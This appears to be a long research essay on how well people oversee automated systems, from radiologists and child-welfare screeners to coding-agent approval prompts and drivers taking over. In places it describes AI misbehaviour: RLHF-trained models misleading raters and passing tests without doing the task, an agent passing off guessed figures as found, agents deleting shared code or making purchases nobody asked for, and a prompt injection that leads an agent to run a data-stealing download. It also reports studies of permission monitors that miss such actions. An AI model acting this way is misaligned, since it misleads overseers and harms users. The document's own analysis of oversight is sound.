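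Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then revise it. This technique, called cognitive forcing, didn't help, although thinking about the case and committing to an answer first should make people harder to sway. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, the group that judged first got 52% right, about what guessing would give, while the group that saw the AI's answer first got 65%. The judge-first group's accuracy before seeing the AI's answer had not changed significantly over the four blocks, so they could still do the task, but whenever they switched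 to the AI's answer in the last block, they gave up a correct one.

These participants also became less confident in their own first answers, although those answers were no worse than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

That would have been sensible, given what they had been told. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. If there are only two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 0.96 × 0.25, or 24%, of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.04 × 0.75, or 3%. A doctor who believes the 96% figure should therefore side with the AI in eight out of nine disagreements, unless something about the particular case favours the doctor's answer.

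The same arithmetic shows why a decline in the AI's accuracy is hard to notice. This doctor would disagree with the AI about three of the first ten recordings, four or five of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and seven or eight of the last ten. Only the last block looks very different, and the procedure didn't tell participants who had been right. A decline in a more reliable AI would be even harder to notice. If its error rate quadrupled from 0.5% to 2%, the share of cases in which this doctor disagreed with it would rise only from 25.25% to 26%, and the doctor's own mistakes would hide the change. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can track many cases at once, are better placed to notice such a decline than a doctor treating patients.

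The trial tested a breakdown rather than a rare error by a system that otherwise works well. The AI always got worse in the same order, and the last block combined wrong answers with mismatched pictures, so it is unclear which affected participants more. Participants knew only each patient's age group and sex and where on the body the sound had been recorded, whereas a doctor would usually also have vital signs and a general impression of the patient. The first block is closer to ordinary use of a good AI. In that block, participants got 81% right, but they would have got 90% right by accepting all the AI's answers.

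### What wrong suggestions do to radiologists

An earlier experiment found that wrong advice misled even very experienced radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories that guide a patient's next steps. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

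| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These gaps probably exaggerate the harm, because right suggestions help radiologists and the comparison doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. The most experienced group also had only five people, and the "AI" was a simulation that erred in 30% of the later cases.

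*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) addressed two of these problems by using a commercial AI and comparing the same readers' performance with and without it. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone and again with the AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on points in these images slightly less often with the AI.

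The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly gave the all-clear 21% of the time alone and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm by themselves. Only two did so with the AI, even though it had marked three places, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. A low score may have reassured readers about something that had worried them. The missed cancers had no mark or score to prompt a second look. People supervising automated search feeds also noticed the automation's omissions less often than its false reports.

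Sossavi and colleagues' experiment is more favourable to human reviewers. Four radiologists acted as second readers on mammograms from 220 women. An AI had made the first reading in about half of the cases and a human in the rest. The odds that the second readers overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, and they corrected more errors when they knew whether an AI or a human had read the images first. Most of the additional corrections were of false alarms. Across all cases, the second readers cleared 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first readers had missed.

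The second readers had good reason to be suspicious of the AI, which by itself correctly cleared 72% of healthy cases, compared with 85% for the human first readers. Even after the extra corrections, final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a human did. The second readers also dismissed 13 correct warnings from the AI. The experiment shows that radiologists can be critical of an AI that is worse than they are, but it doesn't show that they could supervise one that is better.

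Experience seems to make people harder for an AI to influence, whether or not the AI is right. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 brain scan readings as normal without the AI but only 7 of 30 when it showed them false findings. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal both times. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026) found similar independence, but in this case it was harmful. The AI correctly identified every severe case of the heart valve disease in the study, while cardiologists alone had misdiagnosed about a fifth of them. With the AI's help, the cardiologists' diagnoses changed little, and those of the most experienced changed least.

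A reviewer can also recognise the right answer and fail to act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee radiologists with wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that trainees had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI.

Radiologists may well miss some cancers because the AI does, but screening with AI can still miss fewer overall. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with the usual reading by two radiologists in a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and the false alarm rate was the same. The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from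 radiologists' ability to correct the AI, because the AI also determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan.

### When a person and an AI beat either one alone

A reviewer improves on an AI's decisions only by overriding it in the right cases. Under the override formula given earlier, more than half of the overrides have to be right if all mistakes are equally bad. A reviewer who is generally less accurate than the AI therefore has to recognise the unusual cases in which their own judgement is better.

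*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of how often people manage this, covering 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the human–AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a human in the loop does. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

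| Performance of the combination | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Compared with the better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 |
| Compared with the better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

People usually did better with an AI's help, but when the AI was better than they were, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments that used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%, so for every 100 reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination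 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task also tend to know when to trust themselves.

These results count against expecting human review to stay useful as AI overtakes the reviewers. But they concern average accuracy, and a reviewer who slightly lowers the average could still prevent a disaster. The experiments are also several years old and vary greatly, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks may not represent how people use AI at work. The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, although that gain could have been due to chance.

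On average, neither explanations of the AI's answers nor information about its confidence made a significant difference. The finding about confidence casts doubt on showing users how confident the AI is, one of the remedies for automation bias that Dratsch suggests in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think these results are too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that participants typically judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included feedback. In those, people and AI together did slightly better than the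 better of the two alone (+0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither result clearly differed from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Together they then did clearly worse without feedback (−0.31) and tended to do better with it (+0.30).

None of the experiments varied feedback alone, so the better results may have another cause, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, it makes sense that people can't learn when to trust an AI if they never find out when it was wrong. That learning is slow when errors are rare. If an AI errs 0.5% of the time, a session of 30 cases has only about a one in seven chance of containing an error, so reviewers would mostly learn from feedback to agree with the AI.

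### What the child-welfare screeners knew

Reviewers have a better chance of spotting a wrong answer when they know something the system doesn't. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a computer-generated score of the risk to the child helps staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been.

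The screeners were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it.

The system calculated its score from county records. The screeners had heard what the caller alleged, and they could look up the family's history themselves. If a caller described a serious injury to a child whose family had a long record with the county, a low score would have looked odd. The fault corrupted the score but left the screeners' other information intact, so the human check did not fail along with the system. The study can't establish which information led a screener to disagree with the score, but these other sources are the most likely explanation.

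This is some of the best evidence for human review, because it comes from real decisions by people who did the job every day. But the researchers judged a score to be wrong by comparing it with the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction of what will happen to a child. A score based on faulty inputs is also a different problem from a sophisticated system's subtle misjudgement, because someone who knows the family can spot faulty inputs without being any better than the system at weighing hundreds of pieces of information.

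### Checking an agent through its own account

People who use an AI agent also have knowledge it lacks, because they know what they want. But much of what they know about the agent's work comes from the agent itself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in three studies of an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents.

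In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and could inspect its plans, a written record of its actions and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

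Some mistakes depended on what the user wanted. The agent assumed the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay less, and only two people noticed. On another task, a participant saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and considered that good enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that people will probably still have to review agents' work as the models improve, since users change their minds and don't state all their preferences in advance.

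The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers from a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% from a short text with links to evidence, and 65% from a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly, because a step such as looking up the child's ticket price appears in the plan whether or not the agent finds the price.

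For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the agent's record. Every participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
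| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. The new display therefore helped people find the same number of errors faster, but made them more confident about the errors they missed. The study had so few participants that it could have failed to detect a real effect on accuracy, and the size of the increase in confidence is very uncertain.

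One cause may have been the green check marks beside requirements recorded as met. The researchers created these by hand from the agent's own record, so the marks made the record easier to read but repeated any false claim that a requirement had been met. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. That gave them independent evidence, as the child-welfare screeners had, but several said they wouldn't go to that much effort in everyday life.

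### Errors that survive human approval

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. Raters can reward only what looks right to them, so training discourages the errors they notice but not the ones they miss. It can even encourage errors that look better than an honest answer.

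Suppose an agent can't find the child's ticket price. If it admits this, raters approve of the answer 40% of the time, because they wanted a total. If it estimates the price and labels it as an estimate, they approve 50% of the time. If it uses the estimate without saying it is one, most raters don't notice and 80% approve. Training on these ratings favours the unlabelled guess, even if nobody intends this and the model has no goal of deceiving people.

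In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge a model's computer programs and its answers to questions about long texts, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After the training, the model's work was correct no more often, but people approved more of it and were more likely to accept wrong answers.

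The models in that experiment were much weaker than today's, and raters with more time or better tools might have done better. Developers can reduce the problem by training on tasks that software can check, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. However, a model may then learn to pass the tests without doing the task correctly. The problem remains where human judgement is the only measure available, as with much advice and analysis.

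The experiment is stronger evidence that remaining errors are hard to see than the general argument about fluency, because it identifies a process that selects for such errors. Mitchell and colleagues described a feedback loop in which approvals from tired users who have stopped reading carefully shape later training. In the experiment's process, even careful raters would pass on their blind spots. If later reviewers have similar knowledge and tools to the raters, they will tend to miss the same errors. A company that measured its reviewers' catch rate on an older model's mistakes could then greatly overestimate the share of the new model's mistakes they would catch.

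## What happens when people approve an AI agent's actions one by one

Coding agents can keep a person in the loop by asking them to approve individual actions. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, carries out a programmer's requests by editing files and running commands on the programmer's computer. Anthropic says that in Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, and waits for the programmer to answer an approval prompt.

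### What the programmer sees and decides

When a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, the agent may need to install a package, run the test, change two files and run the test again. Each step can produce a prompt showing the proposed action. The programmer can approve the action once, approve it and stop further prompts for that kind of command, or refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of these decisions at dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of a project.

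A command doesn't always show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through without any approval prompt. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. A few reports involved both problems.

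For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Practitioners' decisions about what to let an agent do depended on how risky the action was, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. They were fairly comfortable with limited, low-risk access and much less so with destructive commands or sensitive data. But time pressure and trust in the agent also affected how closely they checked its actions.

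### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people use these controls. The figures on users' settings are from June.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Approval prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
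| Interactive sessions that started with prompts turned off | 25% |

Many of the rules were very broad. About 5% allowed any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. The second kind is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can also delete files or send data.

The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve carelessly. Suppose a careful programmer would refuse 30 of 1,000 requests. Someone who clicks "no" 30 times at random would also approve 97%, but would catch only about one of those 30. If only two of the requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%, and someone who approved 97% would look overcautious.

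Changes in the approval rate over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a rate of 93%. The rate could have risen because users paid less attention or because the agent proposed fewer bad actions.

Before a larger task, the agent can write a plan, which the programmer approves or sends back with changes. Programmers rejected 39% of these plans, so they don't approve everything they see. But a plan contains many more things to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting it often just means asking for a revision. We therefore can't use the gap between 39% for plans and 3% for commands to work out how many bad commands programmers approved.

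Programmers' own accounts are better evidence of careless approval. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, which was not a significant difference. Careful code review won't necessarily make up for careless approval, because a command can expose a password or delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code.

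In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after accounting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than others did, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the survey can't show what caused the differences.

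People also intervene for reasons other than dangerous commands. In the same survey, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, while only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. Misunderstandings and poor approaches are much easier to see in a plan than in a prompt about a single command, which may partly explain why users reject so many more plans.

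### The study of 1,053 testers

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests people should have refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

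The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared human approval with an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester backing up the automated check would have added very little. Testers caught six of the 116 commands the check missed, which would have reduced the share that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's. The commands the check missed were evidently harder than average for testers too.

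About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check's refusal rate didn't change with session length. The drop among testers fits the experiments in which people missed rare targets or stopped watching reliable automation. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been faster, less careful workers from the start.

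Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses. If every tester had done as well as the early group, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, and more than four in five testers would still have approved a dangerous command. Testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, or seen no reason to care.

That second possibility is a serious limitation. Testers in an artificial environment lose nothing if a command wipes the files, so they may not bother to read each prompt. Programmers working on their own projects have much more to lose, and they know what their files are for. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a working programmer may have already answered thousands of harmless prompts. The catch rate in everyday use could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

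Swapping in the command also made the test unusual. When an agent does something dangerous by mistake, the action is usually related to its task. For example, Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and tried to delete the shared copies on a server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. The inserted command probably had less to do with the tester's work, which should have made it easier to notice. The low catch rate therefore suggests that many testers didn't read the prompt, rather than that they read it and misjudged it. The swap may also have made the command easier for the automated check to catch, because the check compares each action with what the user requested.

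The study reported how many dangerous commands each side stopped, but not how many harmless ones, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In the March tests, an earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a check with these two rates would stop about nine of the ten dangerous actions in every 10,000 and block about 40 harmless ones. The benefit outweighs the harm if a mistaken block only makes the agent try another approach, as it usually does.

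Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result in an announcement promoting auto mode, which lets the agent work longer without interruption. This commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study.

People did much better in the closest independent comparison. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel arrangements. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 60% of this overreach and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

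Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Nearly two in five of Yan's actions were overreach, the prompts described each action in plain language, and participants had nothing to do except judge them. They spent less than two and a half minutes on all 18 actions. Some may also have welcomed the extra help. Most participants in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they hadn't requested but which posed little danger.

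Results from Yan's other groups suggest that fewer prompts may not be enough to make people careful. For 44 participants, a model let eight harmless actions through and requested approval only for the other ten, which included all the overreach. These participants blocked 54% of the overreach. Another 35 participants set their own rules in advance for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

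### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm rated 7 or higher counted as serious, which includes deleting records from a company's live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

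These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurs across all sessions. If programmers ran 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones, the published percentages would imply about six seriously harmful manual sessions and seven automatic ones. Auto mode would be worse overall if its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. If they were flagged less often than manual ones, its advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest.

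Programmers also chose which mode to use. Those working on live systems may have kept manual approval because the work was dangerous, so more harm in their sessions wouldn't show that manual approval caused it. The grading may also undercount harm in auto mode, because the grading model may miss the same kinds of harm that the automatic check lets through. The comparison is some evidence that removing prompts wouldn't lead to much more damage, but it can't establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

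### The automated check

Claude Code's auto mode gives most approval decisions to a second AI model. Actions that only read files go ahead without its review, and so do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can usually undo them. For most other actions, such as shell commands, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the second model to approve an action. A quick first stage approves most actions and flags the rest for a slower second stage to reconsider. When the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the programmer.

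The check does worse on mistakes an agent makes while trying to complete its task. In March, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates on deliberately ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer system, without always making clear which jobs the user was entitled to cancel. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%. In 51 of these, the agent edited a file directly, which the check doesn't examine. The check missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures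 with the company's 17%, because their tasks were a stress test, not ordinary work.

Much of the problem is missing information. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks in three products on the same tasks. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions, and the other two products' checks approved 80% and 93%. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the rules to the requests, Claude Code's check approved only two of the 24.

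A programmer might have caught some of these actions, because people know which files belong to a colleague even if they never mention it. Neither study gave the same actions to human reviewers. The testers in Anthropic's study could recognise a clearly dangerous command without private knowledge, so their low catch rate doesn't show how well people would do when they have information the check lacks. They would still have to read the prompt, and it would have to show which files the command affects.

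In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads, and wants more independent confirmation that auto mode stops them. In one example, a software package tells the agent to download some files before running a test, and the program that downloads them steals data. A person who saw only that command would also have little chance of noticing the theft.

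### Where people still approve

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. Its documentation now lists auto mode as the normal starting mode for Claude Code in the terminal on every plan. Users can switch back to Manual mode or write rules that still require their approval for particular actions.

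The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business depends on), even though its own study found that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if people read a few important requests much more carefully than a long series of routine ones. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and the developers of safety-critical systems in Wu and colleagues' survey didn't report taking more care.

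Human review did stop an AI agent from inserting malicious code into a public software project in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The project's maintainer refused to approve the change. AISI's *Incident Report* found that no real-world harm resulted, but warned that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases, through human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. The maintainer was judging a proposed change to a familiar project, which is closer to reviewing finished code than to answering dozens of approval prompts in a day.

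## Whether drivers and pilots can take over in time

When a machine acts continuously, a person can notice a failure, know what to do about it, and still act too late. A car at 120 km/h covers 33 metres every second, even if its driver isn't ready to take over. A coding agent, by contrast, can pause for hours until a programmer answers an approval prompt.

### How long a driver needs

To take over from an automated car, a driver has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation on the road, decide what to do, and brake or steer. Researchers call the time available for this the time budget. It matters most under conditional automation, where the driver may watch a film until the car signals them to take over. The time budget runs from that signal until the car reaches the situation it can't handle.

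Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one large set of results they cite, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In data from four car manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers, the average was about 1.1 seconds. Manufacturers' test drivers are usually trained to expect trouble, which may explain part of the difference.

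Average takeover times are a poor guide to safety because some drivers take far longer than most. Takeover times also depend on conditions such as traffic. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic.

Researchers often test drivers with seven seconds' warning. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h signals the driver to take over seven seconds before it would reach a stationary lorry, which is then 233 metres away. The car keeps its speed until the driver brakes hard, slowing it by 7 metres per second every second. Once braking starts, the car needs 79 metres to stop.

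| Driver starts braking after | Distance left to the lorry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (the average) | 143 metres | Stops 63 metres short |
| 4.6 seconds | 80 metres | Only just stops |
| 6 seconds | 33 metres | Hits the lorry at 91 km/h |

With a ten-second budget, the slowest of these drivers would stop 54 metres short. But the car would have to recognise the problem from 333 metres away, and cars that request help early will sometimes ask when they don't need it. Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may treat very early requests as false alarms and ignore them. Researchers recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, but Liang and colleagues would prefer cars to adjust the budget to the driver and the situation.

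A car can also remain in danger after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads, in cars whose drivers were supposed to watch the road throughout. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the two vehicles came closer to colliding in the next five seconds than in the previous five, measured by how soon they would have hit each other at their current speeds. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

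The same data offer some support for human supervision. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off, so these drivers were often paying attention. But the data include only takeovers that happened, so they can't show how often a driver should have taken over and didn't.

### When the car gives no warning

A car can request help only if it detects that it needs it. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases where the system misjudges the road or plans the wrong path and therefore makes no request. The driver then has to notice the danger unaided. An AI agent that confidently proposes a wrong refund fails in the same way.

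In 1999, the psychologist Dick de Waard and colleagues tested whether drivers would take over when an automated system failed, in a study that de Waard recalls in the lecture *Automatisch rijden* ("Automated driving"). Twenty people drove a simulated car on an automated motorway, where the system controlled the car and could keep it very close to the one in front. In one condition the system failed and drivers had to take over the speed control to avoid ending up 10 centimetres from another vehicle, but half of the participants did nothing.

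Ten people failing to respond in a simulator doesn't establish how often real drivers would fail to respond. Participants may have expected the researchers' system to recover on its own, or cared less because nobody could get hurt. They did rate that drive as the riskiest, so they noticed the danger at some point. De Waard and colleagues concluded that if a system can be expected to fail, its driver shouldn't have a passive role and its failures should be obvious.

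Later work with real cars suggests that watching the road isn't enough either. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes a closed-track experiment by Victor and colleagues. Participants were told about the system's limitations before the drive, and they kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 38% did nothing when the car drifted into the next lane, and more than 30% failed to avoid a stationary object. These drivers could see what was happening but apparently expected the car to deal with it, a problem that a camera tracking their gaze would not have detected.

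### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

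| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards a phone that was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the pedestrian, whom it classified at first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
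| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. It had tracked her the whole time but never predicted her path correctly. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, even though it might have made the crash less severe. The design relied on the operator at that point, with 1.2 seconds left, but a driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would not have touched the controls before impact.

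But the operator was supposed to be watching throughout, and the NTSB found that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its failure to guard against complacency.

Uber had removed or neglected several other safeguards:

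- It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving, without fully replacing them.
- It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, less than five months before the crash according to Fortune (2019).
- It had cameras that recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.
- The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

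Everyone expected Uber's experimental system to make mistakes, so the crash is weak evidence about nearly perfect automation. It is much better evidence that a company may leave out other safeguards once it has a person to rely on. Each missing safeguard left more work to an operator whom hardly anyone was checking. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention live, and made Volvo's safety systems available again during automated driving.

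### Why Google gave up on human backup

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, reached a similar conclusion several years earlier. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) recounts that in autumn 2012 the software was good enough for Google employees outside the project to try it on the motorway part of their commutes. The volunteers signed a promise to pay attention all the time and knew that cameras would record them.

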